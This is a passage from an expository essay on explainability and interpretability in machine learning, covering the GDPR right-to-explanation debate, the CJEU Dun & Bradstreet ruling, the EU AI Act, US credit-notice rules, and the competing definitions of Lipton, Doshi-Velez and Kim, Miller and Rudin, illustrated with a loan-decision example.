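| Recital 71 | No | When the lender decides automatically | The Article 22(3) safeguards and an explanation of the decision |

None of these provisions mentions transparent models, post-hoc explanations or any technical method. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) points out that the wording sets no baseline for what type of explanation people should get or when it is sufficient.

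### The dispute over whether the right exists

Two months after the EU adopted the regulation, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman announced a "right to explanation" at a workshop on interpretability in machine learning. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), they wrote that the law would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. For example, a loan applicant should be able to find out which features matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to members of a minority.

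Goodman and Flaxman also assumed that people can explain an algorithm only if they can articulate and understand the trained model. If they were right, the law would influence the lender's choice of model, and a neural network would be hard to defend. But they were mainly summarising the regulation for computer scientists and offered little legal analysis of which provision created the right or how much a company would have to disclose.

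Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi supplied that analysis and reached the opposite conclusion in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They separated explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. A lender gives the first kind when it says "We refuse applicants whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of their income" and the second when it says "We refused you because your debt payments are 45 percent of your income." It can explain its system at any time, but it can explain a decision only after making it.

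They noted that Article 22(3) does not list an explanation and that Recital 71 is not binding. They considered the omission deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed a binding article that included an explanation of the decision, and legislators left the explanation out of the final article. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, usually before there is a decision to explain, so they can cover only the system.

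Article 15 was the hardest for Wachter and colleagues to reconcile with their argument, because people can use it after a decision. They argued that its wording is the same as in Articles 13 and 14, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They concluded that people have only a limited right to be informed about the system, but recommended that legislators add a right to explanation to Article 22.

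Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017). They accepted that no article is called a "right to explanation", but argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision amounts to one. They held that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it must at least enable her to use her other rights. An applicant who knows only how the lender's system works in general may not know what to contest.

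Selbst and Powles also rejected the division between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most trained models always give the same output for the same input, so anyone with the applicant's data and a complete explanation of the model can work out the decision in her case.

This is clearly true of the lender's three rules, but a complete list of the neural network's weights would not give the applicant a reason she could follow. The argument therefore works much better for transparent models. A lender with a black box would have to explain the individual decision separately, which Wachter and colleagues said the law did not require.

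Wachter and colleagues had the stronger case on Article 22, because its text plainly omits a right to an explanation. Their reading of Article 15 was weaker, because the right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't find out the reasons for it. The CJEU later relied on this point.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt next proposed a type of explanation that companies could offer whether or not the law required it. They developed it with the computer scientist Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. The lender with the neural network could write:

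"If you had missed no payments in the past year, we would have approved your loan."

The statement is true of the invented network, whose output for that application is 0.36, below the limit of 0.50. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result in future.

To find a counterfactual, the lender's software searches for an altered application that is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the desired output. It minimises

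λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and y′ is the desired output, say 0.49. The first term is small when the model's output for the altered application is close to the target. The second term, d, is the distance between the two applications. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

Wachter and colleagues recommended measuring the distance by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. Without the division, a change of 100 euros in income would count for far more than one missed payment, because the number is larger. Adding up the changes also favours counterfactuals that alter only a few features, so the result is usually short enough to read.

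A counterfactual is easier to check than the coefficients of a surrogate model, because an auditor can run the altered application through the network and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the counterfactual is correct about the network's behaviour, but it does not describe how the network computes its output. Neither the lender nor the applicant has to understand the network.

There is also usually more than one counterfactual. Lower debt payments would also have got the applicant her loan, and a lender could choose whichever statement suited it. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several. Given both statements, the applicant would learn that either change alone would have been enough, which she could not tell from the letter based on LIME. But a counterfactual doesn't guarantee a later approval, because the lender may still refuse her after she clears her missed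 payment if her income has fallen or it has retrained its model.

Counterfactuals can expose a model's dependence on information it should not use. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted American law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission-test scores. For some students, the closest counterfactual raised their test score and changed their race to white. A student who received that explanation would have good grounds for a complaint without seeing the network's weights.

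Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, extended this into a criticism of explainable AI research. They argued that most of the field was producing simplified approximations of complex models, which they compared to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where an approximation fails can use it well, but a lay person who takes it as an explanation may be misled.

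They drew on philosophy and psychology to argue that people want explanations of why one thing happened instead of another, selected from the many possible causes and given in a conversation. They therefore called for interactive post-hoc methods, rather than transparent models, to make decisions easier to contest.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The question came before the CJEU after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, known in the proceedings as CK. The contract would have cost her 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough.

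The agency had only produced the assessment, while the operator had refused the contract. Article 22 can still cover such cases. In an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

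The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved in scoring her. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose anything more, but lost in October 2019. The court noted that the company had told CK it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at her score.

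The City of Vienna then refused to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already done enough. CK challenged the refusal, and Vienna's Administrative Court asked the CJEU what the law required. The Administrative Court also saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, since it described CK's credit standing as very good, yet the assessment used by the phone operator had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

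An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK the data used about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the information. This would have made a secret model about as transparent to CK as the three loan rules are to the clerk.

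On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. It reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, and cited Recital 71 in support. The Court thus recognised the right that Wachter and colleagues had failed to find in 2017, but based it on the access provisions rather than the safeguards of Article 22. Selbst and Powles had taken a similar position.

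The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from this duty.

Transparent models therefore do not automatically satisfy the law. A lender can't just send the applicant the weights of a logistic regression and leave her to work out the answer. If the lender used the three rules instead, it could easily comply by telling her which rule applied and which figures the rule used.

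The Court also suggested a simpler option for credit profiles. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can provide for a black box.

The suggestion is hard to reconcile with the requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied", since a counterfactual shows how a model behaves but not the procedure it follows. The Court did not resolve this, and did not discuss surrogate models or neural networks. If a lender sent an applicant LIME's coefficients, the applicant could object that they describe the surrogate and not the network. Accurate counterfactuals would probably be safer. Neither explanation would be enough if it contradicted the real assessment. If Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" led to a different result from the assessment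 the operator used, the agency had to explain the difference.

The CJEU held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR.

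The judgment treats secrecy and complexity differently. A judge can examine a secret model and weigh the company's interest in keeping it secret. But showing a judge a model that is too complicated to understand does not help, so the company has to find another way to explain it.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses both "interpret" and "explain". Article 13 concerns high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Companies that provide these systems must make their operation transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them, such as lenders) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must also, where applicable, describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

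Here "interpret" applies to the output, not the model. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to the interpretation tools and methods available, and a provider could plausibly comply by supplying a black box with such tools. The wording therefore differs from the usage of researchers who call a model interpretable only if people can read it, and is closer to what DARPA wanted for its analysts and operators.

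The European Commission's 2021 draft already contained a version of Article 13, as Nannini and colleagues describe. Negotiators added Article 86 later. If a deployer uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly and adversely affects someone, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

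Article 86 also covers decisions that are only partly automated. If a clerk considered the network's output and then refused the loan, the applicant could still use it. But the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds most in cases outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

An explanation of the system's role may give the applicant little information. The lender could write that the network estimated her probability of default at 70 percent and that the lender's policy is to refuse anyone above 50 percent. This would describe the role accurately, but she would not know why the network produced that figure. Courts have not yet settled whether "the main elements of the decision" include the reasons behind the network's output.

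The Act also treats some transparent models differently from others. Its introductory recitals exclude systems based solely on rules that people have written for automatic execution. If the lender's staff wrote the three loan rules, the Act probably does not cover those rules, though the GDPR still does. The Act could well cover a similar list that an algorithm learned from past loans.

In June 2026, the European Parliament approved amendments to the Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted them on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date covers listed uses such as credit assessment,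 so Article 13 will apply to the lender's system from December 2027.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the same chapter as Article 13. An applicant who invoked Article 86 before December 2027 would probably face the objection that no system yet counts as high-risk for this purpose.

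A separate part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It also proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council compromise appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure. A recital in a June draft of the Council's negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still contained the clarification about contracts.

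The EU had not adopted any change to Article 22 by early December 2026. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, but negotiations could not begin until the Parliament had agreed its own. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expected the Parliament to do so in February. Its joint draft report largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). On 19 November, a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions and academics urged legislators not to weaken data protection, in a statement that the French human rights league published as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

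### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and amended it in 1976 to give applicants who are refused credit a right to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender may name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against her. The regulation's sample form includes "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "Length of employment".

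In the commentary's method for points-based scoring systems, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of a reference group, such as applicants who just passed, and lists as reasons the factors on which she fell furthest short. The lender may list only factors that the system scored, and must include every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

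These rules suited readable scoring systems, which assign points to each factor. The model computes its score from those points, so the lender can take the reasons directly from them. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another method, such as a surrogate model, to estimate how much each factor contributed.

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions based on complex algorithms* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its credit decisions. The Bureau noted that some lenders rely on post-hoc explanations, but warned that these only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable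 models.

The loan applicant's LIME-based letter would look like an ordinary American notice, even though it doesn't show how her debts and missed payment interact. The notice could also omit what she would have to change to get the loan. CK can expect a fuller explanation under the CJEU's judgment. But the American rules are strict about accuracy, and the regulator's 2022 position gives lenders a reason to choose a model that lets them verify the reasons for a decision.

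### Whether the law favours post-hoc explanation

Rudin objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that the GDPR requires only an explanation, not an interpretable model, and that it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The first objection still holds, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act obliges a lender to replace its neural network with a rule list, even one that would predict defaults just as well. The second is weaker since the CJEU required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", though nobody has yet tested how strictly courts will apply this requirement to surrogate models.

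A short post-hoc explanation of a single decision suits the law well, because people usually ask for an explanation after the decision, they need it in plain language, and the company may be able to keep its formula secret. But complying is cheaper with a readable model, since the company can easily produce an accurate explanation and has much less to fear from an auditor.

Timing also weakens the claim that legal demands gave "explanation" its post-hoc meaning. The surrogate method TREPAN dates from the 1990s, and LIME came out in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR. In its solicitation, DARPA cited the needs of analysts and operators, not legal rights.

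The law more likely strengthened a meaning that was already spreading. Counterfactual explanations are the clearest case, because their inventors designed them with the GDPR in mind and stated in their paper's title that the black box could stay closed. The CJEU's suggestion about changes in a person's data has since given companies a legal reason to use something similar. But the regulation's wording did not make this outcome inevitable. In 2016, Goodman and Flaxman concluded from the same provisions that people would have to be able to understand the model itself.

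## Interpretability as the wider term

DARPA used "explainable" as its general term and counted interpretable models as one route to explainability. Many machine-learning researchers instead used "interpretability" for anything that helps people understand a model, with explanation as one way to provide it, or treated the two words as synonyms. Lipton set out the broad sense of "interpretability" most fully, in a paper for a 2016 workshop on human interpretability in machine learning.

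### Several ideas behind one word

Lipton argued that interpretability is several distinct ideas rather than a "monolithic concept", and he began with the reasons people ask for it. Researchers usually score a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers on test data. People want an interpretation when this score leaves out something they care about, such as whether a hiring model's decisions are ethical or whether a model will keep working after conditions change.

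One of his examples is a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, they would have received less aggressive treatment, and the prediction could have become false. A good test score would not have revealed this problem, but someone who could see how the model used asthma might have noticed it.

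Lipton sorted the ways of understanding a model into two groups and called both interpretability. The first, transparency, concerns how the model works, and the second, post-hoc explanation, concerns what people can learn from it besides its predictions.

### Transparency at three levels

A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, they can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, as the clerk can with the three loan rules. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thought the limits of human cognition would keep disagreements within several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range, since three rules and three thousand are only three orders of magnitude apart.

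A decision tree can be large even when each prediction takes only a few steps. If every path through a tree has nine questions, the whole tree can contain 511. A clerk can easily follow one application from top to bottom but could not keep the entire tree in mind. Lipton suggested that simulatability might therefore have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed to reach a single prediction.

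A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a medical decision tree, for example, one branch might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with obscure or anonymous inputs is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic.

Lipton warned that even a weight with an obvious meaning can be fragile, and gave the example of flu vaccination. In an invented case, a vaccine halves the risk of flu, from 20 to 10 percent among old people and from 4 to 2 percent among young people. Of 1,000 old people, 800 have had the vaccine, and of 1,000 young people, 200 have. Overall, 8.4 percent of the vaccinated catch flu, compared with 7.2 percent of the unvaccinated. A linear model trained only on vaccination status will give vaccination a positive weight, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that the vaccine causes flu.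 If the model also includes age, the weight becomes negative.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a single solution, even on new data. That guarantee would reassure a lender that retrains its model automatically every month. Deep learning offered no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. But algorithmic transparency would not help a rejected loan applicant, because a proof about training doesn't explain why she was refused.

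### When a linear model is harder to follow than a network

A model can have some of these three properties and lack others, so Lipton rejected the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with very many features is not simulatable. One with heavily engineered features, such as the logarithm of one quantity divided by a moving average of another, is not decomposable. Neural networks usually work on raw or lightly processed features, so at least their inputs make sense to people.

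The table applies his three notions to four models a lender might use. The small network has three inputs, two units in its middle layer and one output, which makes 11 parameters.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules written by staff | Yes | Yes | Not applicable, as there is no training |
| Logistic regression with 400 engineered features | No | No | Yes |
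| Network with 11 parameters and plain inputs | Yes, with a calculator | Inputs only | No |
| Network with thousands of parameters and plain inputs | No | Inputs only | No |

An applicant could check the small network's arithmetic in a few minutes and still have no idea what its middle units stand for. A person can therefore work through a model without understanding it.

Lipton's argument is strong against the claim that a whole class of models is interpretable, but weaker against people who mean only models with a few plain features. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review by DARPA's psychology team, states that decision makers can understand a simple model such as logistic regression and justify its results to shareholders and regulators. This is plausible if the model has five features, but not if it has 400.

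How much the argument matters in practice depends on how often a linear model needs obscure features to compete. Lipton cited his and colleagues' work on medical records, in which linear models approached the performance of neural networks only by losing decomposability. This one case doesn't show that the same would happen with loans.

### The kinds of post-hoc explanation

Lipton described four common kinds of post-hoc explanation, the most familiar of which is text. For example, Samantha Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and another to put the first model's strategy into words. The second model learned to imitate explanations that human players had given, so its output could sound right without describing the first model's decisions.

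Researchers also use visualisation. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues altered pictures to strengthen the response of chosen units in an image-recognition network, and dog faces appeared all over the pictures. Lipton thought this probably happened because the network had learned from many images of animals.

Local explanations, such as saliency maps and LIME's coefficients, describe the model's behaviour near one input. A saliency map typically shows how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Lipton cautioned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

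Finally, a system can explain by example. The software finds the cases that the network represents most similarly to the current one and shows them to the user, much as doctors refer to case studies to support a treatment.

Lipton pointed out that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense. They can give reasons for a decision, but nobody can inspect the brain process that produced it, and a different process may produce the reasons. Anyone who restricts "interpretable" to transparent models therefore has to say that a loan officer's decisions are not interpretable either.

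Lipton regarded the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation as useful but "not absolute". Some methods used after training try to establish what a model's parameters do, and he counted this aim as transparency. If the lender's engineers examined their finished network and found a unit that responds only to missed payments, their method would be post-hoc in timing, but they would have learned something about how the network works.

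Lipton used "interpretability" broadly, but he warned that developers who optimise explanations to please people may end up with ones that are plausible but misleading. He compared this to admissions officers who attribute their decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race or gender.

### Defining interpretability by its effect on people

Lipton asked researchers to specify which kind of interpretability they were claiming and to provide evidence for it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim described what that evidence could look like. They complained that researchers relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Some showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models, such as rule lists, interpretable and then looked for the best model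 in that class.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to people or present it to them "in understandable terms". A later survey, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), uses nearly the same words. Because the definition mentions explaining, it includes post-hoc explanations. It also depends on what counts as an explanation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They hoped to arrive at working definitions through experiments.

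They did not think every system needs to be interpretable. For example, people accept that computers sort letters by postal code without giving explanations. An explanation is unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that they trust the system even though it is imperfect.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. They can't calculate the effect of something they left out. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to write down everything that fairness requires. Developers might design a medical system to control patients' cholesterol and overlook whether patients will take the drugs. Safety raises the same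 problem, because engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. An explanation can make the effects of such gaps visible, though it does not fill them.

This argument is the best reason for grouping transparent models and post-hoc explanations together, because both can reveal what the developers forgot. It also sets a standard for them, because a surrogate that leaves out how debts and missed payments interact could hide the kind of problem people were looking for.

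### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on a real task. If researchers have built a system to help doctors diagnose a particular disease, they should measure how well doctors diagnose the disease when they use it. They should also compare the system's explanations with ones that people have written. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but takes a lot of experts' time.

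Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, which lay people can do. Researchers might show volunteers two explanations and ask which is better. Or they might give volunteers an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. In another variant, volunteers say what would change the output. Oregon State's experiment for DARPA included a test much like forward simulation, in which people without AI training predicted a game-playing program's next move.

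Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a substitute for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, and try to improve a model's accuracy without making the tree deeper. This makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand shallower trees better.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the results of human-grounded tests to depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether that explanation is "the model itself or a post-hoc interpretation of a black-box model". The same test would thus apply to a transparent model and to a surrogate for an opaque one.

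In the loan example, the result then depends heavily on the test. Suppose researchers give one group of volunteers the three rules and another group the surrogate's coefficients, and ask each group to predict the decisions of the model behind them. Both groups could get every answer right, because the surrogate and the network agree on all eight decisions. The surrogate would do worse if the researchers asked for the network's probability of default instead. For an applicant whose only problem is a short time in her job, the surrogate gives 0.13, while the network gives 0.26. Counting rules or coefficients would show no difference, since there are three of each.

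Doshi-Velez and Kim also expected the best method to vary with the task. A doctor at a bedside has little time to read an explanation, while a scientist may spend hours on one. They proposed building a large table showing how well each method worked on each task, then using machine learning to find the factors behind the results. One entry might record how well shallow decision trees helped doctors identify pneumonia in young patients. They admitted that filling in the table would be expensive, because every entry requires an evaluation in a real application.

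### Justifying a prediction

In *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017), a survey for a workshop on explainable AI, Biran and Cotton used "interpretability" more narrowly, calling systems interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human" (quoted in *Explain To Decide*, 2023). They divided the research into work on interpretable models and work on interpreting and justifying predictions.

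Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, match this division to Lipton's transparency and post-hoc explanation. But they note that Biran and Cotton applied "interpretability" only to a model's internal operations, so a system could justify its outputs without being interpretable. Biran and Cotton therefore used the same two categories as Lipton but defined "interpretability" more narrowly.

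A justification gives reasons to accept a decision. The lender might tell the applicant that people with debts as high as hers often fail to repay. That claim could be true, and a good reason to refuse her, even if the network had ignored her debts.

Justifications can still be useful. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) used knowledge of the subject matter to generate justifications in ordinary language for people without machine-learning expertise. In their experiment, the justifications significantly helped people decide whether a prediction was accurate. Satisfaction also rose, but the help in judging accuracy is the better result. It still concerns whether predictions were right, not how the model made them.

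### Miller's use of the words as synonyms

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) widened Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability to the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A person may understand the cause of one decision without understanding how the system works in general, so Miller's definition allows for post-hoc explanation. He then equated interpretability with explainability.

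However, Miller kept "explanation" separate. He followed Lipton in treating it as post-hoc interpretability, which is one of several ways to understand a system's decisions. Another is to build a system whose decisions are easier to understand in the first place. Christoph Molnar adopted the same scheme in the chapter *Interpretability* of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, using "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably and reserving "explanation" for accounts of individual predictions.

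Miller's main purpose was to bring social science into the field. He surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, and Mittelstadt and colleagues later drew on his review for their criticism of explainable AI. He illustrated the findings with an imaginary program that identifies spiders, beetles and other small animals. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a beetle and not a spider, the program can answer that the animal has six legs. It doesn't have to mention eyes, wings or stingers, though it would need them to rule out every other animal.

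Miller also argued that showing someone the chain of causes behind a decision is not the same as explaining it. Most lay users could not understand the chain, and the experts who build models are poor judges of what lay users find helpful. If he is right, a transparent model provides accurate material for an explanation, but someone still has to select the part that answers the user's question.

Judging explanations by their effect on people can mislead, because people also explain things to persuade, as Miller noted. If the aim is to make users trust a system, he wrote, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better than the true cause. Such an explanation would not help users who want to understand a decision.

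### Whether one word hides a difference

The strongest case for using "interpretability" as the wider term is that all these methods aim to help people understand a model well enough to trust it, correct it or object to it. Whether people reach that understanding can't be determined from the type of model alone. A rule list can be too long to follow, and a surrogate can reveal that a classifier is detecting snow instead of wolves. Using a single word for the goal lets researchers compare every method by its results, and nobody can claim success simply by choosing a decision tree.

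One objection to the wider term is that reading a model and approximating it carry different risks. A clerk may misunderstand the three rules, but they are the rules that decide the case. The LIME-based letter can be clear and still wrong about the network. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) uses another broad word, "intelligible", for both routes, but attributes "transparency and veracity" only to models that are interpretable in themselves. A simpler model that stands in for a complex one may conceal important details. As a remedy, the paper proposes an interactive system that lets users keep asking questions until they are satisfied. This helps if the further answers come from the network, but a user who keeps questioning the same surrogate will only learn more about the surrogate.

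Lipton, as well as Doshi-Velez and Kim, can reply that they never asked anyone to ignore the difference between transparency and post-hoc explanation. Lipton named the two separately and wanted researchers to specify which they meant in every claim. Mittelstadt and colleagues also use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but they still warn about approximations, which shows that a shared word need not hide the difference.

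Researchers can also test an interpretation directly, whatever they call it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes this case with two interpretations of how a translation system handles gender. In one, the system uses a person's profession as a proxy for gender, and in the other it uses gender directly. Both are reproducible, but they predict different behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input, so testing the system on such input can show which one to act on.

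This reply works for researchers who qualify their claims and choose demanding tests. But Lipton himself complained that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Doshi-Velez and Kim's sample experiments would not reliably catch an unfaithful explanation either, because they measure which explanations people prefer or how well people predict the model's outputs. Adding a test of faithfulness would fix this without a second term. However, a bank regulator could require an "interpretable" model, meaning one that people can read, and find that the lender had kept its neural network and used the LIME-based letter to comply.

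## The case for keeping the two terms apart

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants terms that would stop a lender from presenting an explained neural network as an interpretable model. In her 2019 article against explaining black boxes, Rudin calls a model interpretable only if people can understand the model itself. She uses "explainable machine learning" to mean building a black box and then a second model to explain it. She considers this practice dangerous for high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine, bail and credit. She also argues that researchers who confuse the two ideas overlook the option of not using a black box.

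### Interpretability as a constraint on the model

Rudin thinks interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, because what makes a model understandable depends on the field. She writes that designers usually make a model interpretable by constraining its form so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what experts know about the subject. For example, a lender could require that the estimated risk never falls when an applicant misses more payments. For tables of meaningful features such as income and debt, Rudin often favours sparsity, which means using few features or rules, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Sparsity would not help with photographs, because using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier easier to understand.

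Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned this definition into a formula. To build an interpretable model, software looks for the model f in a family F that minimises

(1/n) · Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

The family F might contain all possible rule lists. Each zᵢ is one of n training examples, such as a past loan and whether the borrower repaid it. The loss measures how badly the model does on that example, and the first term averages the loss over all the examples. The penalty is larger for models that are harder to understand, and C sets how much accuracy the designers would give up to reduce the penalty. The constraint is a strict limit, such as a maximum of five rules.

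Suppose the lender measures the loss as the share of past loans that a list gets wrong, and adds a penalty of C = 0.01 for each rule before the final "otherwise". Its current list has two such rules and gets 20 percent of past loans wrong, so its total is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. A list with three such rules that gets 19.5 percent wrong has a total of 0.195 + 0.03 = 0.225, so the software keeps the shorter list. An extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point.

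LIME also minimises an error plus a penalty for complexity, but its error is the difference between the simple model's predictions and the black box's. In Rudin's formula, the error is the difference between the model's predictions and what actually happened, and there is no black box to imitate. She wants the two terms to mark this difference.

The definition doesn't specify which constraints are enough to make a model interpretable, so a regulator who adopted it would have to decide. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, such as models whose output must rise with a certain variable. A neural network with thousands of weights could meet that constraint and still be too complex for the clerk to follow. Rudin and colleagues therefore distinguish fully from partially interpretable models, and generally prefer the former for tabular data.

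### Why a surrogate must be wrong somewhere

Rudin's main objection to explaining black boxes is about faithfulness. Her argument goes as follows:

1. In the most common use of the word, an explanation is a separate model that imitates most of the black box's behaviour.
2. If this model were completely faithful to the black box, people could use it instead and would not need the black box.
3. An explanation that cannot replace the black box must therefore differ from it somewhere, and is wrong there.
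4. If the explanation agrees with the black box in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent. People who don't know whether an explanation is right can't trust it, and so can't trust the black box either.

The last step is too strong for anyone who can run both models. On the DNA dataset, TREPAN's tree and its network gave different outputs in about one in seven cases, but a researcher could identify those cases by comparing the outputs. A loan applicant usually can't make that comparison because she has access to neither model.

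The surrogate can give the same answers as the original model for different reasons, so agreement between them doesn't show that the surrogate explains the model's decisions. Suppose the renters in the lender's records are exactly the people whose debts exceed 40 percent of income. If the model refuses people with debts above that level and the surrogate refuses renters, the two will agree on every recorded case. The lender would then tell applicants that it refused them for renting, although the model didn't use that information.

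Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. In the data she has worked with, age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race. The resulting explanation might be that the model predicts a person will be arrested because they are black. A judge or defendant who read this would misunderstand what the model does.

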